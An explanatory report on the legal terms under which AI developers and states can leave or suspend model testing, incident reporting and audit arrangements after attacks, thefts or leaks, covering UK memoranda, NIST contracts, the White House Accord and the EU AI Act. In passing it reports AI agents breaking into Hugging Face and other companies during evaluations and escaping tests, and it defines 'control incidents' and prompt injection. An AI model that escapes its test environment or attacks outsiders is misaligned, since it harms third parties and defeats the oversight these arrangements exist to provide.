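# Whether AI developers and states can withdraw from evaluation, reporting and audit arrangements after a hostile incident

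## What these arrangements are and what counts as leaving one

AI developers let governments and outside firms test their most capable models. They also report some accidents to public authorities, exchange security information with competitors and hire auditors to review their safeguards. A few governments have promised one another similar help. Most of these arrangements are voluntary.

Whether a party can leave after an attack, a theft or a leak depends mostly on the legal form of its promise. A party to a voluntary arrangement can usually leave at will, at most after a notice period (the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect). A developer cannot withdraw from a statutory duty, though it can sometimes escape the duty by giving up the activity that the statute covers, such as selling a model in a given market. A state can leave a treaty, but only on the grounds and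 with the notice that the treaty or the general law of treaties provides. A hostile incident therefore makes the least legal difference in voluntary arrangements, such as testing agreements, where a developer usually needs no reason to leave and the attack serves mainly to explain the decision to the public. A state that wants to leave a treaty may need the attack as its legal ground.

An "arrangement" here is any agreement, pledge, code, contract or treaty under which a developer or state lets others test, inspect or audit its work, or keeps them informed about it. An arrangement need not include "verification", which means that someone else checks whether the developer's or state's statements about its AI work are true.

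### Who gives what to whom

In a model evaluation, the developer gives an evaluator access to a model, and the evaluator reports what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's new name. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable models of their day, for the British government. It also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's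 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to the announcement, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which can be more dangerous than the versions they sell. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit new directives from the commerce secretary, so the terms can change with the government of the day even when nobody leaves. A White House framework for testing models' hacking ability, complete by August 2026, is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported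 in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

Incident reporting runs one way, from the developer to an authority, and begins only after something has gone wrong. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. A paper by its staff, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), says that the obligation to report generally comes from a law, regulation, order or agreement, though companies can also report by choice.

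In the United States, it is currently unclear whether incident reporting is mandatory or voluntary. On 9 October 2026 Axios published a statement in which the White House's AI task force described notification as a national security obligation. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A week after the statement, NIST, NSA and CISA listed "Notify Government" among ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The task force's statement does not create a statute, so it is uncertain whether a developer that stopped reporting would face any consequences. European law provides a firmer basis for reporting but has gaps. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the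 Act covered OpenAI's best-known incident of 2026 but may not cover later ones. If the law does not cover an incident, the developer has no legal reporting duty from which to withdraw.

Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. A participant can stop contributing long before it resigns. The Forum's staff warn that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear it will expose them to regulatory penalties or lawsuits, or give competitors an advantage. They also advise against schemes in which sharing accidentally triggers a reporting duty, because companies would then share less.

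An auditor examines the developer more than the model, checking whether the company's controls and monitoring work as it claims. The main American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the Accord has no legal force. Each company commits to working with an external auditor or evaluator, who reports to a committee of the company's own board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories share neither an auditor nor a method. At a meeting in December, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord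 on Thursday* (2026). Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace it.

Only evaluation and audit involve verification. An incident report or shared warning is the developer's own account, which the recipient takes largely on trust. A developer that ends testing but keeps sending reports continues to cooperate visibly but removes the means of checking what it reports.

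### Three kinds of hostile incident

A hostile incident is an attack, theft, sabotage, leak or retaliation that affects a party to an arrangement. It also includes a break-in by an AI system under test, even if no person intended harm.

Sometimes an outsider attacks a party to the arrangement, or uses the arrangement to gain access. If criminals steal a tester's login and reach a developer's unreleased model, the developer can object that the arrangement is a security weakness. Each additional agency or network with access gives attackers another place to break in, and a model without its safeguards is more valuable to them than the public version. The strength of this objection depends on what the outside body holds. An evaluator that queries a model over a monitored connection exposes less than one that keeps a copy. If the thieves came in through the developer's own network, cutting off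 the evaluator would not fix the weakness they used.

A partner can also do the harm itself, by leaking, spying or retaliating. For example, a ministry might pass confidential test results to a domestic competitor, or punish a company for an incident it reported voluntarily. Better security would not prevent this, because the ministry was entitled to the information. A developer or state that no longer trusts its partner to keep the agreement may reasonably want to leave, even if every technical safeguard worked. But a leak by a partner and a theft from a partner can look alike for weeks, and a party that already wanted to leave has an interest in believing that the partner leaked the information.

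The remaining possibility is that an AI system attacks an outsider while it is being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes several similar cases. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during tests run by Irregular, an outside security firm, and Meta blamed a break-in by one of its models on a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing. In such cases the testing itself did harm, which gives several parties a reason to stop it. The developer may distrust the tester's set-up, the tester may not want to answer for the developer's model, and the victim's government may want the tests to end. But the incident is also evidence that the model needed testing, so it supports changing the test conditions at least as strongly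 as it supports leaving the arrangement.

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA helps distinguish this last kind from an outside attack. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in what the agencies call a control incident the AI system is the source and acts without instruction from its operator or any adversary. An incident in which an agent follows malicious text planted by a hacker (a "prompt injection") therefore counts as an outside attack, even though the agent did the damage. This matters to a party thinking of leaving because a developer can blame an adversary for a prompt injection, but only itself and its tester for a control incident.

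### Withdrawal and its substitutes

Larkfield, an invented developer, lets an equally invented national Institute test its models before release. It can reduce its part in four ways.

Withdrawal is a party's decision to end its participation for good. For example, after thieves copy a model from the Institute's servers, Larkfield withdraws by writing that it will submit no more models and that the agreement ends in thirty days.

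Suspension is a temporary halt to some or all duties while the arrangement remains in force. After the same theft, Larkfield stops delivering models until the Institute has rebuilt its network, but continues to report incidents. The Institute keeps its claim to future access. The weakness is that a suspension without a condition for resuming can last as long as a withdrawal.

A party can leave an arrangement by not renewing it, without accusing anyone or deciding to terminate. Larkfield's two-year agreement expires in March, and Larkfield does not sign another. Governments have the same option each time a term or a political commitment comes up for review. Britain and Canada chose to renew in October 2026, recommitting their two AI institutes to sharing information and exploring coordinated evaluations, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

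A member can formally stay in an arrangement while giving evaluators less access, and this form of withdrawal is the hardest to see from outside. Larkfield remains a signatory and praises the Institute in public, but it now delivers the finished product two days before release instead of a model without safeguards two months before.

UK AISI experienced something like this in September 2026. The institute stated in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, as reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, counted a second refusal by Anthropic within a month. According to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the wider restriction came from a White House request that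 the companies hold new models back until US agencies had reviewed them. Access returned after 17 days. The voluntary agreements appear to have stayed in place throughout, so a count of signatories would not have shown any change. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said afterwards that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

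The pressure in that case came from a government outside the agreements between the developers and UK AISI. An evaluator or government that is party to an agreement can also leave it. The Institute might stop testing Larkfield's models after one of them escaped from its test network and attacked a hospital, to avoid being responsible for another attack. It might also stay in the agreement but do less. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and companies that promote independent evaluators can also limit their access or stop using them, as the Associated Press reported in November 2026 in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

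### The instruments compared

Whether a developer or state is free to do any of this depends on what it signed. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of shared intent, usually without legal force. A code is a set of practices that many companies sign up to, and a non-binding state dialogue is a series of official talks not based on a treaty. One relationship often involves several instruments, such as an MoU for testing and a contract for confidentiality, so a party can be free to stop the tests but still have to keep them confidential. The table gives the usual position, though individual texts differ.

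| Instrument | Who may leave | Notice | Duties that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoU | Either side, for any reason | Whatever the text provides, usually without legal force | Usually none under the MoU itself; separate confidentiality contracts continue |
| Contract | Either side, on the contract's terms or after a serious breach by the other | The period in the contract, which may be shorter after a breach | Commonly confidentiality, return or deletion of material, and payment for work done |
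| Voluntary code or pledge | Any signatory | Usually none | None under the code; statutes on the same conduct still apply |
| Statute | No company by its own choice; it can only give up the activity that the law covers, and the legislature can repeal the law | Not applicable | All duties while the company remains within the law's scope, and often those arising from earlier events |
| Non-binding state dialogue | Either state, by ceasing to attend or to share | None in law | None from the dialogue; each state's secrecy laws and other agreements still apply |
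| Treaty | A state, on grounds in the treaty or in general treaty law | The period in the treaty, often three or six months in arms control | Full duties during the notice period; afterwards, responsibility for earlier breaches and duties under other treaties or customary law |

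## The exit terms in voluntary testing and audit agreements

Few of the published texts contain exit terms. The British memoranda and the White House Accord have no termination clause, and NIST has announced CAISI's testing agreements without publishing their terms. Without such a clause, leaving is easy, but nobody has agreed in advance who deletes the model, who keeps the test results or what either side may tell the public. A template research contract from NIST covers most of these points, but NIST did not write it for testing frontier models.

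### The British memoranda

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs memoranda with developers for the government. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company gives the institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, exchanges information with it about capabilities and risks, and does joint research with it. The memorandum runs for 36 months from the last signature, probably until late 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it has no clause on termination, notice or suspension.

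A fixed term has little effect in a non-binding document. If Google DeepMind refused to supply a model after four months, DSIT could not ask a court to order access for the remaining 32. The term mainly sets a date for both sides to discuss renewal, and it lets the company leave quietly in 2028 by not renewing.

The wording on access is also so loose that it may be impossible to prove a developer has withdrawn. The memorandum does not define "priority", set a minimum testing time before release, or specify whether the institute receives models without their safeguards. A developer that delivered a model late and with every safeguard in place could argue that it had complied with the memorandum.

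Besides testing, the agreement covers government services, a version of Google's Gemini model built around England's national curriculum, automated laboratories and British scientists' access to the company's research tools. A company angry about a leak from UK AISI would have little reason to renounce the whole agreement, because it could stop supplying models for testing and continue the other work.

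The memorandum does not affect binding agreements between the parties, so a separate confidentiality contract would continue on its own terms after an exit. The memorandum itself has no confidentiality clause. It requires both sides to follow data privacy law, but that law protects personal data and would not cover test results or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under another term, taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competing for government work. If ministers threatened the company's contracts because it had stopped testing, Google could cite that term, though only as a political argument.

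DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) contains weaker commitments than Google DeepMind's agreement. It too is voluntary and not legally binding, and it has no end date. On testing, it says only that the parties' work "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with UK AISI, for example through a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI did not promise access to any model, so it could end all testing without departing from the memorandum. The older partnership may have stricter terms, which the memorandum does not alter. Google DeepMind's agreement does include a promise, which observers can compare with the company's conduct.

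### NIST's template research contract

American federal laboratories often work with companies under a binding contract called a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). NIST's general template is its *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). Organisations that join NIST's AI consortium, which develops ways of measuring AI systems, must sign a CRADA, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. The consortium has its own version, which NIST amended in 2026.

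Neither the template nor the consortium's version is the CAISI testing agreement. The consortium does not evaluate commercial products, according to the statement NIST has approved for consortium members. The template is still evidence of what NIST asks for and concedes when it writes a binding contract with a company.

Either party can end the template agreement on thirty days' written notice, without giving a reason. NIST can end it immediately if a foreign company or government takes control of the collaborator. The parties first submit any dispute to the people who signed the agreement, and if they cannot reach a joint decision, either party may terminate immediately. A developer that blamed NIST for a leak could try to terminate this way, but it would have to keep performing its obligations while the dispute was open.

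The template's rule for suspension is narrower. Its "force majeure" clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of an unforeseeable event outside its control, such as war, sabotage of equipment or an order from a court or public agency. The party must have taken reasonable care, give prompt notice and resume as soon as it can. An attack that destroyed the test servers would probably qualify, but a theft that left them running probably would not, because the developer could still perform. For the same reason, a government order to stop could excuse the developer, but an informal request might not.

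When the agreement ends, NIST must return or destroy the material that the collaborator supplied, unless the two agree otherwise. This would presumably include any copy of an AI developer's model. But the template does not require NIST to certify the destruction or let the collaborator inspect its systems, so a developer that left because it distrusted NIST's security would still have to trust NIST to delete the model.

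The duties on proprietary information, intellectual property, licensing and liability survive termination, with no end date. After termination, NIST may use the collaborator's confidential information only for the agreed research. It must also make its "best efforts" to keep that information secret, unless freedom-of-information law or another law requires release.

The definition of proprietary information excludes information that becomes public "through no fault of NIST". If thieves break into the developer's own network and post its test records online, NIST no longer has a duty to protect the posted records. Its duty continues if its own carelessness let the records out, even though anyone can read them. Who was at fault also affects whether the developer has a good reason to leave the agreement.

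After withdrawal, both NIST and the other party may keep and use the data that the research produced, subject to their confidentiality duties. Before publishing any of it, a party must give the other thirty days to look for trade secrets and patentable inventions. The template does not let the reviewing party block findings because they are embarrassing. The review requirement also survives termination because it is in the article on intellectual property.

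The template also limits confidentiality by preserving whistleblower protections, including federal employees' right to communicate with Congress and to report a substantial danger to public health or safety. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which covers models that outsiders submit to another NIST testing programme, has the same exception. An official who learned something alarming from a test could therefore still report it through those channels after the developer had withdrawn.

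The consortium's amended contract limits members' public statements about the consortium to one fixed paragraph, and NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" if they go further. Members must also send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST's guidance does not cover former members. If the limit continues after exit, an organisation that left over a leak could not publicly explain its decision.

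### What NIST has published about CAISI's agreements

CAISI has announced agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes two memoranda of understanding that set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and CAISI had renegotiated the earlier two agreements by then. Neither announcement includes the text of an agreement, its duration or any procedure for ending it.

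It is therefore unclear how quickly a developer could leave. The 2024 documents were memoranda, which companies can usually abandon at will. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls the 2026 versions only "agreements". If they are binding contracts like the research template, a developer might owe thirty days' notice. The announcement also says that CAISI drafted them to be flexible so that they could keep up with advances in AI. Depending on their wording, this might let CAISI add new tests quickly, or let a developer narrow the access it gives CAISI without formally withdrawing.

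What happens to the models with reduced safeguards is a more serious unknown. If CAISI reaches them through the developer's servers, the developer can close the connection. If CAISI holds copies, someone has to delete them, and outsiders do not know whether the agreements require deletion or set a deadline for it.

Test results may also have reached organisations outside CAISI. Evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists in AI and national security. In 2024 the institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart when advising Anthropic and OpenAI on safety improvements. A developer could not use a duty that bound only NIST to recover results from other agencies or the British institute. Secrecy law would continue to apply to classified results whatever the agreement provided, so a developer that left might still be unable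 to discuss the tests of its own model.

CAISI has a good reason to withhold its test methods, which could help an attacker or help a developer prepare a model to pass. Disclosing the length of a notice period or a rule on deleting models would help neither, so NIST could publish those terms and keep the test plans secret.

### The June 2026 order and the White House Accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that created a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, leads a classified process to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

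The order expressly disclaims any power to create a mandatory licence, pre-clearance or permit for AI models, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* repeats this. The disclaimer protects developers that never join as well as those that join and then leave, since the order gives agencies no authority to block a release because it was not reviewed. It does not settle whether agencies must stop using a model and delete it if the developer withdraws partway through a review, for example after learning of a leak ten days after handing the model over. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray notes that the details were still open to negotiation.

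Those details were due in a framework that the White House declared final on 3 August but did not release. It also did not disclose the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, company representatives were in Washington reviewing what they understood to be a draft. Only participating companies would learn the terms, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The participants may have agreed on a notice period and rules for deletion, but outsiders could not tell whether a company that left had broken them.

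Developers are also less free to leave the review than the disclaimer suggests. Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with many participants could become a general standard of care, and that companies outside it could face informal pressure. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models effectively off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned, as Forlini recounts. A company that refused a voluntary test would have to consider whether officials might use such powers against its next model.

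Each developer that signs the White House Accord promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and hire an outside auditor. Trump called the voluntary accord morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an article in the conservative outlet The Western Journal, reproduces much of the Accord's wording. The reproduced passages contain no duration, notice period or penalty. The companies said they were committed to the controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so withdrawing would be awkward to explain but not unlawful. They also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, no statute backs the Accord, whereas one does back the EU's code of practice for AI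 developers.

No signatory appeared to have left by 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, the last apparently attending for xAI. The companies agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would implement their internal controls. According to the White House statement that CNA carried, each "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The statement describes no new procedure for withdrawal. A company could resign publicly, or miss the dates and remain a signatory.

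### Private evaluators and sharing between companies

A private evaluator usually works under a contract with the developer whose model it tests. The developer controls access both legally and practically, because the model normally runs on its servers and its staff can cancel a login within minutes. A contract may require notice, but an evaluator that sued over a breach would be more likely to win money months later than a chance to test the model before release. The hope of more work from the same company could also discourage it from suing. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit in September 2026 would face the same difficulty unless their contracts protected their access.

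Confidentiality duties normally outlast the work, even if the developer ends the relationship. They tend to cover unreleased capabilities, security measures and test results. The contract's definition of confidential information determines whether the evaluator may say publicly that it lost access. Some non-disclosure agreements cover the existence of the relationship itself, so an evaluator bound by one could not announce that it had been shut out. Under a looser agreement, it could disclose the loss of access but might have to withhold the reason if that was based on confidential results.

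A developer may also control what the evaluator publishes. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports. A developer with that right could delay or block the evaluator's account of why the testing stopped. NIST's template gives the evaluator more freedom, because the company has thirty days to check the text for confidential information but no right to approve it.

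The same problem affects the outside auditors that signatories of the White House Accord are to hire. The Accord's published wording gives them no right to tell the government or the public that a company has dismissed them, or that they resigned because the company withheld records.

Exit works differently under the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. There is no login to cancel, and the other members may not notice when one stops sharing, since a company that has found nothing also sends nothing. If they suspect a member of leaking their warnings, they can stop sending it new ones, but it will still know about the weaknesses they have already disclosed.

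The agreement's limits on how recipients may use information must therefore protect it, as return and deletion do in a testing contract. The agreement's wording determines whether those limits still bind a company that has resigned. If they lapsed on exit, a former member could study its competitors' weaknesses for commercial advantage. Every member has an interest in preventing that, so the agreement is likely to include a clause keeping the limits in force after exit, though trade-secret law might offer some protection without one.

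### How company law treats a change of auditor

American securities law requires a listed company to disclose within four business days that its financial auditor has resigned or been dismissed. The company must do this under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for reporting major events to investors, and state whether its board or audit committee approved the change. It must also describe any serious disagreement with the auditor about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit during the previous two financial years or since, even if they later resolved it.

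The company must then show the former auditor its account and ask for a letter, addressed to the Securities and Exchange Commission, stating whether the auditor agrees. The company files that letter publicly. Companies can still change auditors, but investors learn of the change and can compare the two accounts.

No such duty applies when a company dismisses an AI auditor, because Item 4.01 covers only the accountants who certify financial statements. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies that signed the Accord, but the rule would not require any of them to disclose that it had dismissed the firm that checked its AI safeguards.

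Copying the rule for AI would be difficult. Financial auditors work to common standards, so investors can understand a disagreement about how a company recorded its revenue. The Accord's auditors share no method, as Business Standard reported, so a dispute between a company and its auditor might only reflect different ideas of what an audit is. A detailed statement could also reveal a weakness that the developer had not yet fixed. These objections to publishing the reasons for an auditor's departure apply much less to publishing the date and who made the decision.

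### A worked example

Suppose that Larkfield, an invented developer, is letting an invented national Institute test an unreleased model through a login to Larkfield's servers. The Institute also holds a copy of an older model. On 1 March a newspaper prints some of the Institute's results, including a method of getting past the unreleased model's safeguards. On 2 March Larkfield cancels the login and writes that it is leaving the arrangement. The consequences depend on whether the parties have only a memorandum like Google DeepMind's or a contract on the terms of NIST's template.

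| | Memorandum only | Contract on the template's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the new model | Stops on 2 March, lawfully | Stops on 2 March in practice, though the contract runs until 1 April |
| Tests under way | Stop | Should continue until 1 April, but the Institute cannot run them without the login |
| Copy of the older model | The memorandum imposes no duty to return it | The Institute returns or destroys it when the contract ends |
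| Test results | The Institute keeps them | Both sides keep them; the Institute gives Larkfield thirty days to check any publication for secrets |
| Secrets that the newspaper did not print | Only other contracts and general law protect them | The Institute must continue to protect them, unless a law requires release |
| The printed method | The memorandum imposes no duty of secrecy | The Institute's duty lapses if it was not at fault, and continues if it was |
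| Announcing that access has ended | Either side may do so | Either side may do so, as long as it reveals no protected information |

A notice period protects an evaluator mainly when the evaluator already has the model. Larkfield breaks the template contract by cancelling the login a month early, but the template sets no penalty, and the Institute would gain little from a lawsuit over thirty days of testing. The Institute holds a copy of the older model, however, so it can keep testing that model until 1 April, even if Larkfield wants it deleted immediately. To get the copy back sooner, Larkfield would have to persuade the Institute or use the dispute procedure.

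Whichever document Larkfield signed, its engineers must repair the safeguards now that the method is in print. The Institute's testers have studied the weakness and are well placed to check the repair, but they cannot do so without the login. Larkfield could preserve that check by suspending the other tests and leaving the Institute enough access to repeat the one that leaked.

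## Legal duties that continue after a developer withdraws

After a developer leaves a voluntary arrangement, a statute may still require much of the same conduct. The clearest example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which describes one way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on every developer that sells a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) in Europe. A company that withdraws from the code still has those duties but loses a convenient way to prove that it meets them.

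### The European code and the Act behind it

A signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, according to European Commission guidance, which sets no notice period. Companies can also sign only part of the code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI as having signed only the safety and security chapter, so xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list of signatories and must show by other means that it meets every duty.

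Two articles of the Act set out those duties. Article 53 requires a developer to document how it trained, tested and evaluated a model, and to give the documents to the Commission's AI Office on request. The developer must also give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and cooperate with the authorities.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

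Both articles apply whether or not a developer has signed the code. A developer outside the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", for instance through a gap analysis comparing its own measures with the code's. The Commission also warns that such developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. A company that withdrew to protect its secrets could therefore end up disclosing more of them, although the Act requires the authorities to keep them confidential.

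Testing by outsiders is probably the practice most at risk from a withdrawal. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act. But Article 55 does not mention external experts. The explicit commitment to use them is in the code, so a developer that had withdrawn from the code could argue that tests by its own staff were enough. The Commission would have to reply that outside testing is now part of the "state of the art", which Article 55 requires evaluations to reflect.

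### What the Commission can do to a developer that refuses

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The office may appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including source code. The law firm CMS noted that the draft detailed rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. The final rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

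Unlike a refusal under the voluntary testing agreements, failing to give the Commission access is itself a ground for a fine.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a developer to meet its documentation duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer before the Commission makes a request. If the developer offers then to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Such an offer is voluntary, as signing the code is, but the developer could not withdraw from it once it was binding.

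Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives misleading answers, or fails to comply with a request for information, access or corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

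The Commission cannot fine a developer for withdrawing from the code. Withdrawal could still affect the size of a fine imposed on other grounds, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

Suppose a developer, Larkfield, had a turnover of €2.4 billion last year. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of that, or €72 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less than that. A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million rather than €6 million. Using the previous year's turnover favours fast-growing companies. If Larkfield's turnover tripled to €7.2 billion this year, a fine of €72 million would be only 1% of its current turnover.

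### How far enforcement had gone by December 2026

The Commission has mostly asked developers for information. Its AI Office starts with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient, as the European Commission explained before the powers took effect. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 companies received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

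The Commission's tone became sharper in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture.

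Accounts of the Commission's action differ. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation in October. Virkkunen told reporters in November that requests for information come first and that investigations were also possible. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no sanction. It is therefore too early to know how the Commission would treat a developer that refused to answer its requests.

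The companies may also have a defence under the Act itself. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an internal test. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

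Recital 115, in the Act's introductory text, gives the official some support. It calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). But a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and cannot extend them. If the lawyers are right, the code may be the only European basis for reporting some escapes from tests, and a developer that withdrew from it would have no duty to report them.

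### A signatory that withdraws after a theft

Suppose Larkfield has signed the code and sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. On 1 March it discovers that thieves have copied the weights. On 3 March it withdraws its signature, saying that its filings in Brussels have made it a target.

| Matter | While Larkfield is a signatory | After it withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the model and reducing risks | Required; the code supplies a recognised method | Still required; Larkfield must justify its own method |
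| Using outside evaluators | An explicit commitment, with exceptions | Disputable, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts |
| Protecting the model against attack | Required; the code's measures serve as a benchmark | Still required; Larkfield must show that its protection is adequate |
| First report of stolen weights | Within five days | "Without undue delay", if the theft is a serious incident |
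| Answering requests and giving access | Required | Still required, and probably more often |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it. Larkfield's first report would be due by 6 March. A signatory must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear whether the five-day deadline still applies if a signatory withdraws on the second day.

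Without the code, Larkfield has to report only a "serious incident". Article 3 of the European Union's Act defines this as an incident that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Larkfield could argue that the thieves have not yet used the model and that none of these harms has occurred.

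The Commission could reply that losing exclusive control of such valuable weights is serious harm to property. It could add that the theft is reportable under the code, which the Commission itself describes as adding no duties to those in the Act. Larkfield's argument is plausible on the wording, but reporting is safer because someone could use the stolen model before the Commission hears of the theft.

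If Larkfield put the model on the market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, so the model's release date may matter more than the signature.

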